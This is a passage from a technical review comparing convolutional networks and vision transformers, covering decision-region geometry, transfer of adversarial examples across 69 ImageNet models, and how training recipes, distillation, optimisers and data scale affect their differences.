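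The algorithm computes JᵀJ, picks a random direction with a zero eigenvalue, takes a short step and repeats. A companion algorithm picks directions with non-zero eigenvalues to leave the equivalence class. Benfenati and colleagues ran both for 1,000 steps on small ViTs, including one trained on CIFAR-10. With the shorter of two step sizes, the first algorithm never changed the ranking of the ten classes on CIFAR-10, and the second changed it 2.6 times on average. In one example, the second algorithm altered a picture of a cat so that the ViT classified it as a dog, though it still looked like a cat.

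This method stays on a level set more exactly than correcting the confidence after each step does. But the walk is random and has no target, so it can show that a region continues without showing how far it reaches towards images of other classes. It also takes a lot of computation, because the work of finding the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the matrix's size. Benfenati and colleagues leave larger networks to future work.

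In *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, Benfenati and Marta (2024) extended the theory to convolutions, shortcut connections and ReLUs, and ran related algorithms on a small CNN with 98% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They produced altered zeros and fives that the network classified with the same confidence as the originals. Neither paper compares a CNN with a ViT. The ViT walks take place among the vectors that represent the patches, while the CNN walks take place among pixels, so one would have to convert the ViT's steps into pixel changes before comparing how far the two can go.

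## Comparing models of equal accuracy through transferred adversarial examples

Adversarial examples allow a direct comparison of two networks, whereas boundary distances and region extents describe one network at a time. An adversarial example made to fool one network transfers if the second network also mislabels it. Attack transferability is the rate at which this happens, and it depends partly on how close together the two networks' boundaries lie near the original image.

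### What a transferred example reveals

Models A and B from the diagonal example are an extreme case, because adversarial examples for one don't transfer to the other. A uses only x₁ and B uses only x₂, so moving the point (0.5, 0.5) to (−0.1, 0.5) changes A's prediction but not B's.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) built a similar case from real images. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. Then they altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that the pair had matching signs in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. Only the quadratic model could use this clue. Both models remained easy to fool, but adversarial examples no longer transferred between them.

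The same paper defines the gap between the boundaries of models A and B in a direction d as |r_A − r_B|, where r_A and r_B are the distances from an image to each boundary in that direction. For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the gap was only 0.32. An attack of length 5 was therefore usually long enough to cross both boundaries.

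A failed transfer also gives a lower bound on the gap between the two models' boundaries along d. Suppose an attack moves the image a distance ε along d and crosses A's boundary, and suppose this line crosses each boundary at most once. If B still gives the correct label, r_B is greater than ε, so the gap r_B − r_A is greater than ε − r_A. For example, if A's boundary is one brightness level away and the attack changes the pixels by eight levels, B's boundary is more than seven levels beyond A's.

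An adversarial example that fails to transfer is also a point where the two networks disagree. Unlike the blends on a plane through three photographs, it looks like an ordinary picture and has a correct label.

Evidence from before vision transformers suggested that different networks had similar decision boundaries. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) plotted the boundaries of several ImageNet models on the same plane and found that they aligned very well, which it gave as a partial explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between models.

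### Scoring 69 networks

Hwang and colleagues turned transferability into a similarity score. Let S be the set of images that networks A and B both classify correctly. For each image x in S, let x_A be an adversarial example made on A and x_B one made on B. The transfer rate, in percent, is the average over the two directions:

T(A, B) = ½ (% of S for which B mislabels x_A + % of S for which A mislabels x_B)

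The score is the natural logarithm of T, with T set to a small minimum value if nothing transfers. A network compared with itself scores ln 100, or about 4.6, if the attack always succeeds.

Hwang and colleagues applied projected gradient descent (PGD) to 5,000 ImageNet validation images. PGD takes repeated small steps that increase the network's error and keeps the total change within a limit, here 50 steps and 8/255 per pixel value. Because it recomputes the gradient at every step, the curved paths that can throw off a single step should matter less.

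All 69 networks have an accuracy between 79% and 83%, so none of them has learned the task much worse than the others, as the 2022 ViT had. Restricting the score to S also means that every comparison starts from images both networks classify correctly. These two restrictions make the study a much closer test of the 2022 claim than the original experiment was. They still leave plenty of data, because two networks in this accuracy range must both be right on at least 58% of the images, or about 2,900.

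In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Hwang and colleagues compared a fully trained network with less trained versions of the same architecture. The version from epoch 0 scored 2.84, a transfer rate of about 17%, even though the score ignores images that either network gets wrong. The rate was already about 86% by epoch 20 of 180, so accuracy matters, but small differences in it probably have little effect.

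### Architectures, seeds and training regimes

To interpret the scores between architectures, Hwang and colleagues also measured how much networks of the same architecture differ. They varied the random seed alone, settings such as the learning rate, or the whole training regime, including augmentation and the type of supervision. The percentages below are the scores converted back into transfer rates.

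| What differs | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across the 69 architectures, the mean score was 2.73, or about 15%. Hwang and colleagues probably averaged the logarithms, in which case all these percentages are geometric means, which are lower than ordinary means when the rates vary. For example, two pairs with rates of 5% and 45% have a geometric mean of 15% and an ordinary mean of 25%.

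Even so, the difference is large. About two thirds of adversarial examples transfer between two training runs of the same architecture, but only about 15% do between two different architectures of similar accuracy. Sampling error is too small to explain this gap. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the measurement for ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T on ten sets of 5,000 images, the standard deviation of the transfer rate was only 0.77 percentage points, about half the standard deviation of the region score on 100 planes.

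The 15% covers all 2,346 pairs of networks, including ResNet-50 with ResNet-101, so it isn't a rate for CNNs and ViTs specifically. The paper classifies 39 of the 69 networks as ordinary CNNs and ten as pure transformers, so only one pair in six contains one of each. The remaining networks are hybrids, MLP-Mixers and designs found by automated search.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture contributes more to diversity than training does. The scores do fall in that order, but the training effect is large. Changing only the training regime lowers the ResNet-50's transfer rate from 69% to 26%, about 80% of the way to the 15% for the 69 networks. For ViT-S, it is about 70% of the way. On a logarithmic scale, these fractions are 64% and 52%. The 69 networks also differ in their training, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, so the 15% reflects both architecture and training.

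The comparisons also differ in other ways, so it is hard to say which way the result is biased. The training regimes included distillation, learning without labels, and pretraining on a billion unlabelled images. Hwang and colleagues excluded networks trained with extra data or distillation from the 69, so these regimes may differ from one another more than those of the 69 networks do. Some of the retrained networks probably also fall outside the 79% to 83% accuracy range, since a ResNet-50 trained with a standard recipe scores about 76%.

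### Which networks group together

The pairwise scores also show which networks resemble each other. Hwang and colleagues treated the networks as points in a graph, with the score as the strength of the link between two points, and divided the graph into ten clusters with strong internal links. Four of them are especially relevant here:

| Some of the networks in the cluster | Typical design |
|---|---|
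| ViT-S/16, DeiT-S, DeiT-B, ResMLP-S24, gMLP-S | Patches of 16 by 16 pixels, GELU, layer normalisation |
| Swin-T, Twins-SVT-S, NesT-T, ConvNeXt-T | Patches of 4 by 4 pixels, hierarchy, GELU, layer normalisation |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-101, Wide ResNet-50, Xception-65 | Mostly 7 by 7 filters in the first layer, ReLU, batch normalisation |
| ViT-B/32, R26+ViT-S, RegNetX-320, HRNet-W32 | Mixed |

The first two clusters suggest that self-attention is not the only important difference. ResMLP and gMLP are in the same cluster as the plain ViTs, although they are MLP-Mixers. Similarly, in the 2022 maps, the ViT and the MLP-Mixer both had an "automobile" region that the CNNs lacked. ConvNeXt-T is a CNN, but it is in the same cluster as Swin-T. It also resembled the transformers in how its features curved and how easily its loops could be filled.

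ViT-B/32 is a plain ViT with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, yet it is in a cluster with CNNs and a hybrid, R26+ViT-S, which passes the output of a small ResNet to a ViT. So both the first layer, which turns pixels into features, and the choice between convolution and attention seem to matter. But a single network's placement is weak evidence, because the method had to put every network into one of ten clusters, including any that weren't very similar to the rest.

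*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) supports the idea that the first layer matters. Transfer between transformers depended more on patch size than on model size, and it was extremely high when the patch sizes matched. But patch size had no consistent effect on transfer from ViTs to CNNs, so it can't by itself explain why ViT-B/32 is grouped with CNNs.

Hwang and colleagues also tried to rank the components. They described each network by 13 features, such as its activation function and first layer, and fitted a model that predicts the similarity of two networks from the features that differ between them. They then shuffled one feature at a time to see how much the predictions changed. The base architecture mattered most. The first layer mattered about as much as normalisation, activation functions and attention.

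This ranking is less certain than the clusters, because the features tend to occur together. All ten pure transformers use GELU and layer normalisation, but only three of the 39 ordinary CNNs use GELU, so the fitted model can't cleanly separate the effect of attention from the effects of the components that usually come with it.

Input size also ranked fairly high, perhaps because of resizing. When two networks took images of different sizes, Hwang and colleagues resized the attacked image for the second network. Resizing can blur and weaken a change of a few brightness levels, which would lower the transfer rate even if the boundaries were the same.

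Distillation apparently didn't move a ViT into a CNN cluster. Hwang and colleagues tested a distilled DeiT-S with a version of the score that takes less computation and measures transfer in only one direction. The distilled model was in the same cluster as the ordinary DeiT-S. Kim and colleagues had found that a distilled DeiT-Ti resembled CNNs in being overconfident and easy to attack. Evidently, a network can have those traits without sharing most of its adversarial examples with CNNs.

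### Similarity and ensemble gains

To test whether the score reflects more than responses to artificial changes, Hwang and colleagues compared it with errors on unaltered images. They averaged the outputs of two networks and measured how far the combined error fell below the networks' average error. Across all 2,346 pairs, the correlation between similarity and this reduction was −0.32. Combining less similar networks tended to reduce error more, but similarity accounted for only about 10% of the variation.

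Five networks from a single cluster reduced the error by 12.6%, compared with 14.1% for five networks from different clusters. Five chosen at random reduced it by 14.0%, presumably because random choices usually come from several clusters.

The region score and the boundary gap of Tramèr and colleagues predicted ensemble gains less well than transferability did, but that comparison used only eight networks (28 pairs), so it is weak evidence that transferability is the best of the three measures. The larger result is more useful here because it connects differences near the boundary with differences on ordinary test images.

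### What a low transfer rate can mean

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple approximation for how much an adversarial example made on A increases the loss of B. For an attack of straight-line length ε,

increase in B's loss ≈ ε × cos θ × ‖∇ℓ_B‖,

where θ is the angle between the two networks' loss gradients and ‖∇ℓ_B‖ is the size of B's gradient. An attack can fail to transfer because it is too small, because the gradients point in different directions, or because B's loss changes slowly. Demontis and colleagues identify another cause, which is how much the loss surface varies from one training set to another. An attack can end at a local peak that exists only in the network it came from.

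A low transfer rate therefore doesn't mean that B's boundary is far from the image. Changing every value of an ImageNet input by 8/255 moves it a distance of about 12.2. If B's nearest boundary is flat and only 0.5 away, an attack of this size made on A crosses it only if its direction is within 87.6° of the shortest route to the boundary. Two random directions in this space are typically about 89.9° apart, so an attack with little connection to B's gradient will usually miss. Both models' boundaries can be very close to the image, as Mahmood and colleagues found for their ViTs and CNNs, and still lie in different directions.

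This isn't a serious problem if the question is whether two networks divide up the input space differently, since boundaries in different directions are different boundaries. Slow changes in B's loss are more of a concern. A network that resists every attack, including those made on itself, will have low transfer rates with all other networks, whatever the shape of its boundary.

Recent theory supports the link between similarity and transfer, though in simple settings. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, for linear models, transferability is directly related to how similar the models are. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that transfer rates between two models fell from 98% to 33% and then 5% as the arrangement of their internal features became less similar.

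The relationship is less consistent in full-sized networks. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared many CNNs by how similarly their layers respond to the same images. This similarity could be used to predict transfer rates for some kinds of attack, but the results varied between subsets of the data, so transferability evidently isn't interchangeable with other measures of similarity.

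### How much depends on the attack

Hwang and colleagues checked whether their score depended on PGD. They recomputed it for eight networks with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98. They also tried an attack designed for transformers, generating adversarial examples on ViT-S and testing them on the other 68 networks. The results had a correlation of 0.91 with those from PGD. Attacks restricted to coarse patterns in the image gave similar results.

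A high correlation shows that the pairs keep roughly the same order, but the rates themselves can still change, and newer measurements suggest that they do. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used 500 images that all the networks classified correctly. They made adversarial examples on a standard ResNet-50 with seven attacks, including plain PGD, and tested them on three other networks.

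| Attack and limit | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Highest of the seven, 4/255 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 8.8% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| Highest of the seven, 16/255 | 83.4% | 67.2% | 65.0% |

At a limit of 16/255, the rate for ViT-B ranges from 3% to 65% depending on the attack, so the rate from a single attack can't be treated as the similarity between a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B. But ViT-B had the lowest rate of the three networks for every attack at both limits, which fits the claim that the order is fairly stable. ConvNeXt-B usually had the highest rate, so here the CNN was closer to the ResNet-50 than the transformers were.

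The 65% also needs some caution because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a change as large as 16/255 can damage the image enough to cause errors in many networks, even if their boundaries have little in common. They prefer a limit of 4/255. Hwang and colleagues use 8/255, which lies between the two.

The score also combines the two directions of transfer, so a pair with rates of 5% and 25% gets the same score as one with 15% both ways. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that examples made on CNNs rarely fooled ViTs, while examples made on ViTs transferred better. The 2026 review *In Transformer We Trust?* describes transfer as difficult in both directions, but a comparison of a CNN and a ViT should still report the two rates separately, next to the seed baselines for the same attack.

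### Adversarially trained networks

The low transfer between CNNs and ViTs also depends on how the networks were trained. When Wang and colleagues used PGD with a limit of 4/255 on adversarially trained networks, examples made on a ResNet-50 fooled a ViT-B 8.4% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the pair with standard training. The adversarially trained ViT-B is much harder to fool even directly. PGD examples made on it succeed only 42% of the time, so the transferred examples were a fifth as successful as direct ones. Examples made on the ViT-B fooled the ResNet-50 7.4% of the time, a little under a quarter of the 32.2% rate for direct attacks.

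Two networks of the same architecture can also share very few adversarial examples. Those made on the standard ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained (robust) ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, less often than they fooled the standard ViT-B, partly because the robust network resists attacks in general. But examples made on the robust ResNet-50 also fooled the standard one only 5.6% of the time, although direct attacks on the standard network always succeeded. This rate is low partly because some of the examples had failed to fool the robust network itself.

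Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar effect on a larger scale. They adversarially trained 36 CNNs and ViTs with the same method, then tested how well adversarial examples transferred among some of these networks and their standard versions. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, examples from standard networks reduced the average accuracy of other standard networks to 32.9%. When both networks were adversarially trained, the average was 13.2%. Examples from adversarially trained networks also transferred better from CNNs to ViTs and from ViTs to CNNs.

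These accuracies make the effect look somewhat larger than it is, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images too, and Awad and colleagues didn't restrict the test to images that both networks classified correctly. Wang and colleagues did, and their robust CNN and ViT still shared more adversarial examples than the standard pair. The low transfer between a standard ResNet and a standard ViT is therefore not an inevitable result of one using convolution and the other self-attention.

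## Separating the effect of architecture from the effect of training

Adversarial training is one of many training choices that can move a decision boundary. A published CNN and a published ViT usually differ in several of these choices, so comparing them measures the combined effect of architecture and training.

### How training recipes differ

The table compares the standard ResNet-50 training recipe, as described in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021), with the original DeiT-B recipe from *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron and colleagues, 2020).

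| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight |
| Learning rate | Cut tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90 | Falls along a cosine curve |
| Epochs | 100 | 300 |
| Strong augmentation | None | RandAugment, mixup, CutMix, random erasing |
| Label smoothing | None | 0.1 |
| Other regularisation | Weight decay | Weight decay, stochastic depth (skipping random layers) |

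All of these can affect the class regions, as mixup apparently did for the 2022 ResNet-18.

The training recipe also has a large effect on accuracy. DeiT-B has the same architecture as the original ViT-B, and both were trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. At the same image resolution, ViT-B scored 77.9% and DeiT-B scored 83.1%.

Two training recipes can also give nearly the same accuracy but produce networks with different attention patterns. Santiago Toledo and Martínez added either CutMix or AutoAugment, a set of colour and geometric changes, to a basic recipe for a small ViT. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 55.1% with CutMix and 55.2% with AutoAugment, but only CutMix made the attention local. They trained each version only once, and on CIFAR-10 their full recipe, which included CutMix, had a much weaker effect on locality.

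Training can change which classes lie across the boundary. For each test image, Paiton and colleagues recorded the wrong classes that a ResNet-50 predicted just beyond the boundary in 50 directions. Adversarial training spread these predictions more evenly over the possible classes for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 labels. It also changed which model, ResNet-50 or DeiT-S, had high-confidence regions that extended farther.

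### A controlled comparison

A sound experiment needs several controls, because each rules out a different explanation.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same training images, including any pre-training | The networks differ because their data covered different parts of the input space |
| Same augmentation, loss, optimiser and schedule | The recipe moved the boundary |
| Equal accuracy | One network simply learned the task less well |
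| Several seeds per architecture | The difference is ordinary variation between runs |
| Intermediate architectures | The cause is a component that usually accompanies attention, such as GELU |
| A second recipe | The result holds for only one way of training |

The result should be a comparison between groups of networks. For two groups G and H, define the excess disagreement as

E(G, H) = ½(agreement within G + agreement within H) − agreement between G and H.

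E is the shortfall below the mean seed baseline, discussed earlier with the region scores. Computing E for a ResNet and a ViT trained with the same recipe estimates the effect of architecture, while computing it for two groups of ResNets trained with different recipes estimates the effect of training. The two values can be compared directly.

One can test whether E is larger than chance would produce by dividing the networks into two equal groups in every possible way and checking how often E is at least as large as it is for the real grouping. Three runs per architecture are too few for this test, because six networks allow only ten divisions and the real one would rank first by luck one time in ten. With five runs per architecture, there are 126 divisions and this chance falls below 1%.

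Several intermediate designs already exist, including ConvNeXt. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) describes another, the compact transformer, which uses convolutions to turn the image into vectors.

Nearly equal accuracy is also achievable on CIFAR-10, where the 2022 ViT was about 20 points behind the ResNet-18. Touvron and colleagues trained DeiT-B from scratch on enlarged CIFAR-10 images for up to 7,200 epochs. It scored 97.5%, against 98.0% for RegNetY-16GF, a large CNN. At those accuracies, the two networks must agree on at least 95.5% of the test images, so they would be a much better pair for testing whether networks with similar predictions can have different boundaries.

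### Matching recipes or tuning each network

Some of these controls conflict because a training recipe that suits one architecture can lower another's accuracy. When Touvron and colleagues replaced AdamW with SGD, DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 74.5%. Removing either random erasing or stochastic depth reduced it to below 5%, possibly because the remaining settings no longer worked together. Conversely, Bai and colleagues found that AdamW lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by one point.

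Bai and colleagues compromised by training a DeiT-S for only 100 epochs, without random erasing, stochastic depth or repeated augmentation. It reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the ResNet-50, and the networks were similar in size (22 million parameters for the DeiT-S and 25 million for the ResNet-50). But a DeiT-S trained with its full recipe reaches about 80%.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object that changing the transformer's training recipe for the comparison handicaps it, and that the results are of limited use to someone choosing the best available model. They left each network's recipe unchanged so that every network was at its best.

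Comparing CNNs and ViTs that have each been tuned separately can show whether the networks used in practice differ, but not why. Training both with the same recipe is better for finding the cause, though the result may depend on the recipe. If a difference appears under a recipe that suits CNNs, under one that suits ViTs, and between the best versions of each, it probably comes from the architecture. A difference that appears only when one network trains badly is much less interesting.

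In their 2022 comparison, Somepalli and colleagues matched training in this narrow sense. They trained both networks with the same optimiser and only random crops and flips as augmentation, but chose the learning rate separately for each. Matching the networks on such light augmentation probably contributed to the ViT's low accuracy.

### What the optimiser changes

Somepalli and colleagues also varied the optimiser, using Adam (which AdamW is based on) and SGD with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) as well as plain SGD. SAM looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small harmful change to them. The table gives the region agreement between seeds, with test accuracy in brackets.

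| | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.81% (93.04%) | 83.74% (95.30%) | 87.22% (95.68%) |
| VGG-19 | 81.19% (92.87%) | 80.92% (93.13%) | 84.21% (93.90%) |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.80% (82.22%) | 66.51% (82.04%) | 68.06% (82.18%) |
| ViT | 69.55% (70.89%) | 75.13% (75.49%) | 75.19% (74.72%) |

Somepalli and colleagues conclude that SGD gives more reproducible boundaries than Adam, but their results show this only for the ResNet and the ViT. VGG and the MLP-Mixer had slightly more reproducible boundaries with Adam. The evidence for SAM is better, since it gave the most reproducible boundaries for all four architectures, although its advantage over plain SGD was negligible for the ViT.

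Accuracy doesn't fully explain these differences. Adding SAM raised the ResNet's agreement by 3.5 points but its accuracy by only 0.4.

With the same optimiser, ResNet runs agreed with each other more than ViT runs did, by 8.6 to 12.0 points. With different optimisers, the gap narrows to 4.6 points when the ResNet is trained with Adam and the ViT with SAM, and widens to 17.7 points when the optimisers are swapped.

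These figures measure how consistent one architecture is under one optimiser, so they don't show whether Adam and SAM lead a ResNet to different decision regions. Testing that requires measuring the agreement between the Adam runs and the SAM runs. This agreement can't be much above 83.5%, the mean of the two seed baselines, and a value well below that would show that the choice of optimiser changes the regions systematically.

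### Distillation from one family to the other

Distillation changes the training signal without changing the architecture, so researchers can use it to test whether a ViT student that learns from a CNN teacher also acquires the CNN's class regions.

Somepalli and colleagues compared each distilled student with a network that had the same architecture and initial weights but ordinary training. In almost every combination of teacher and student, the distilled network's decision regions agreed more with the teacher's. The shared initial weights were a good control, but distillation may also have made a weak student more accurate, and that alone could bring its regions closer to those of an accurate teacher.

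Differences in training have less effect on the comparison in DeiT, because the CNN and the transformers trained on the same data with the same augmentation. Touvron and colleagues trained an ordinary DeiT-B and a distilled one, which learned from both the true labels and the predictions of the CNN, a RegNetY-16GF. The ordinary DeiT-B and the CNN gave different labels to 13.3% of ImageNet images. The distilled DeiT-B differed from the CNN on 10.2% of images and from the ordinary DeiT-B on 10.7%, so it agreed slightly more often with the CNN than with the network that shared its architecture.

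Distillation raised DeiT-B's accuracy by 1.6 points and reduced its disagreement with the CNN by 3.1 points. Correcting mistakes on 1.6% of images could have reduced disagreement by at most 1.6 points, so the distilled model's predictions must also have changed on other images.

The choice of teacher also affected the student's accuracy. A CNN teacher with 80.0% accuracy produced a student with 82.7%, while a DeiT-B teacher with 81.8% produced a student with only 81.9%. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the transformer inherits some of the CNN's inductive bias. *Co-advise* (2021) finds that the teacher's inductive bias matters much more than its accuracy, and describes distilled transformers as repeating their CNN teacher's errors.

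Another possible explanation is that a teacher of a different architecture makes different mistakes, so its predictions may give the student more information than a similar network's would, whether or not the teacher uses convolution. *Understanding the Role of the Projector in Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out that nobody had thoroughly demonstrated a transfer of inductive bias. *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports that distilling from a CNN on small datasets gives ViTs attention patterns comparable to those from large-scale pre-training. Attention patterns reflect the mechanism more directly than accuracy does, but they don't show where the decision boundaries lie.

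Bai and colleagues ran distillation in both directions between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, then tested the students on unusual images, where the two models had different error rates. On three such test sets, each student moved only 9% to 33% of the way from its own family's score to its teacher's. They used soft distillation, in which the student is trained to match the teacher's full set of probabilities. Touvron and colleagues found that soft distillation did not improve DeiT-B's accuracy, but training it to match only the teacher's top choice did, so the experiment may underestimate how much distillation can transfer.

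Distillation seems to move a network part of the way towards its teacher. This is consistent with the transferability study by Hwang and colleagues, in which a distilled DeiT-S stayed in the same cluster as the undistilled one.

### Differences that survive matched training

Several earlier studies had reported that transformers were more robust than CNNs. Bai and colleagues tested whether this held for their matched ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, and found that it depended on the kind of robustness.

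The difference in robustness to adversarial examples disappeared when both networks used the same activation function. After adversarial training, the ResNet-50 classified 32.3% of images correctly under a 100-step attack with a perturbation limit of 4/255, compared with 40.3% for DeiT-S. Replacing the ResNet's ReLU with GELU, which DeiT-S uses, raised its accuracy to 40.3%. Under AutoAttack, the modified ResNet and DeiT-S both scored 35.5%.

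Bai and colleagues describe the switch to GELU as adopting the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the architecture. AdamW, which is part of the training recipe, made the ResNet's adversarial training collapse. The experiment therefore shows that a component other than self-attention can account for the whole gap. Kim and colleagues also found that GELU was an important source of curvature.

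Data augmentation explained the gap in robustness to texture patch attacks, which cover up to 10% of an image with misleading textures. The ResNet-50 classified 19.7% of attacked images correctly, compared with 47.7% for DeiT-S. When trained with CutMix, which also pastes rectangles from other images into an image, the ResNet-50 classified 49.1% correctly.

Two networks can be equally robust and still have different boundaries, as the diagonal example showed. These results show that training and activation functions can remove a difference in how easily the networks fail, but they don't show whether the networks fail in the same directions.

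The results for unusual images give more support to an effect of architecture. Bai and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs), ImageNet-C (images with noise, blur and other corruptions) and Stylized-ImageNet (images with altered textures). ImageNet-C is scored by error, so lower is better. The third column shows the best of the ResNet training recipes they tried.

| Test set | ResNet-50, standard recipe | ResNet-50, DeiT recipe | ResNet-50, best recipe | DeiT-S |
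|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.9% | 76.3% | 75.7% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 3.2% | 4.5% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| ImageNet-C (error) | 57.9 | 55.6 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 8.3% | 8.2% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

The best ResNet training recipe closed 34% of the original gap with DeiT-S on ImageNet-A, 57% on ImageNet-C and 53% on Stylized-ImageNet. DeiT-S stayed ahead on all three sets, and Bai and colleagues conclude that the training recipe is not the main cause of the gap, which understates the effect of training. The remaining gaps do show that the networks label some images differently. On ImageNet-A, where accuracy differs by 5.9 points, they disagree on at least 5.9% of the images.

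ImageNet-A is also a biased test for this purpose, because its creators selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The other two sets don't have this problem.

The gaps were smaller with longer training and larger ResNets. After 300 epochs, a ResNet-101 scored 80.2% on ImageNet and DeiT-S scored 79.9%. DeiT-S led by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, 3.0 on ImageNet-C and 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. The ResNet-101 has twice as many parameters as DeiT-S, so the two models were matched in accuracy but not in size.

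*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) repeated the comparison, training every network with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe. DeiT-S remained more robust than ResNet-50, even after a change to the ResNet's convolutions brought the two to similar accuracy. But other design changes produced CNNs that could outperform transformers on unusual images. So the advantage of DeiT-S over ResNet-50 seems to come from architecture, though not necessarily from self-attention.

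Pinto and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with state-of-the-art networks. All were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, so the comparison at least controlled for the data. Pinto and colleagues measured dependence on the background as the loss in accuracy when a background from another class replaced one from the same class. The loss was 4.5 to 7.0 points for BiT ResNets, 4.0 to 4.5 for the four transformers, and 2.9 to 3.6 for ConvNeXts, which placed the transformers between the two groups of CNNs. Across the other tests, which included calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images, neither family was consistently better.

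### Architecture compared with objective and data

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared how much architecture, the training objective and the training images affect how well networks predict activity in the human visual system. According to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes the study, CNNs and ViTs predicted this activity about equally well under matched training, and the objective and the images mattered more than architecture.

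Baghel and colleagues found a larger role for architecture when they predicted electrical activity recorded from the scalps of ten people. Two ResNet-50s, one trained with labels and one without, had almost identical correlations with the recordings (0.670 and 0.673). A ResNet-50 and a ViT that had both learned to match images with text gave different results, but the difference depended on whether the analysis kept the ViT's patch vectors separate or pooled them.

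The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Conwell and colleagues used the best-matching layer of each network for each brain region, while Baghel and colleagues compared all the layers and found that the families diverge mainly in the deep ones. Neither study measured decision boundaries. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found that networks with very different designs share many internal features, but two networks can share features and still combine them into different class regions.

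*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compares the effect sizes more directly. It tested how well features from frozen networks predicted finger measurements in photographs of hands. When trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-L explained 40.5% of the variation and DeiT3-L, a large ViT, explained 37.9%. Pre-training the ConvNeXt on the larger ImageNet-22k raised its score to 45.5%, so the additional data had about twice the effect of the architecture.

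Networks trained without labels or with text scored about 55%. The paper attributes this mainly to the training objective, but that is less certain because these networks had also trained on far more images.

Initial weights can matter too. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, used meta-learning to find starting weights that let a network quickly learn new tasks of a given type. In one task, networks learned a simple rule about coloured shapes from five examples. Across four architectures, average accuracy ranged from 63.5% to 71.7% with random starting weights, but only from 82.3% to 85.8% with meta-learned weights.

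Meta-learning didn't always make architecture unimportant. In modular arithmetic with 20 examples, the transformer's error was still twice the CNN's. These were small networks on artificial tasks, but the results are relevant to pre-trained image models, which also start their final training from learned weights.

### Whether more data narrows the difference

According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), early experiments found that ResNets were more accurate than ViTs after pre-training on smaller datasets but less accurate after pre-training on larger ones. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained both families on about 300 million images, the ViTs needed only a quarter to half as much computation as the ResNets to reach the same performance. Putting a ResNet in front of a ViT helped slightly at small computing budgets, but the benefit vanished for larger models.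 This suggests that built-in convolution becomes less useful as models and budgets grow.

Later CNNs removed most of the ViTs' advantage. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that ConvNeXts matched or outperformed Swin transformers of similar size after pre-training on ImageNet-22k. Smith, Brock and colleagues pre-trained CNNs on JFT-4B, which has about four billion labelled images, in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). Their best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and the CNNs matched the published results of ViTs trained with similar amounts of compute.

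There is much less evidence about decision boundaries. Raghu and colleagues found that large ViTs learn local attention from 300 million images but not from ImageNet alone, so more data can make a ViT's early layers more like a CNN's. None of these studies measured how agreement between the two architectures' decision regions changes as the amount of data increases, and similar accuracy doesn't show that the regions are similar.

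Judging by the diagonal example, more data should make CNNs and ViTs agree more only where it covers new parts of the input space. Larger image collections usually include new kinds of scene as well as more examples of familiar ones. The two families should therefore agree more on photographs with more data, but may still disagree on blends and other inputs that remain rare in any collection.

This would be straightforward to test with a ConvNeXt and a ViT trained on 1%, 10% and 100% of the same large dataset, with several seeds at each size. The excess disagreement E is the right measure because more data would probably make runs of the same architecture agree more, and this effect alone could raise raw agreement between the families.

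## Inferring which image features each architecture uses

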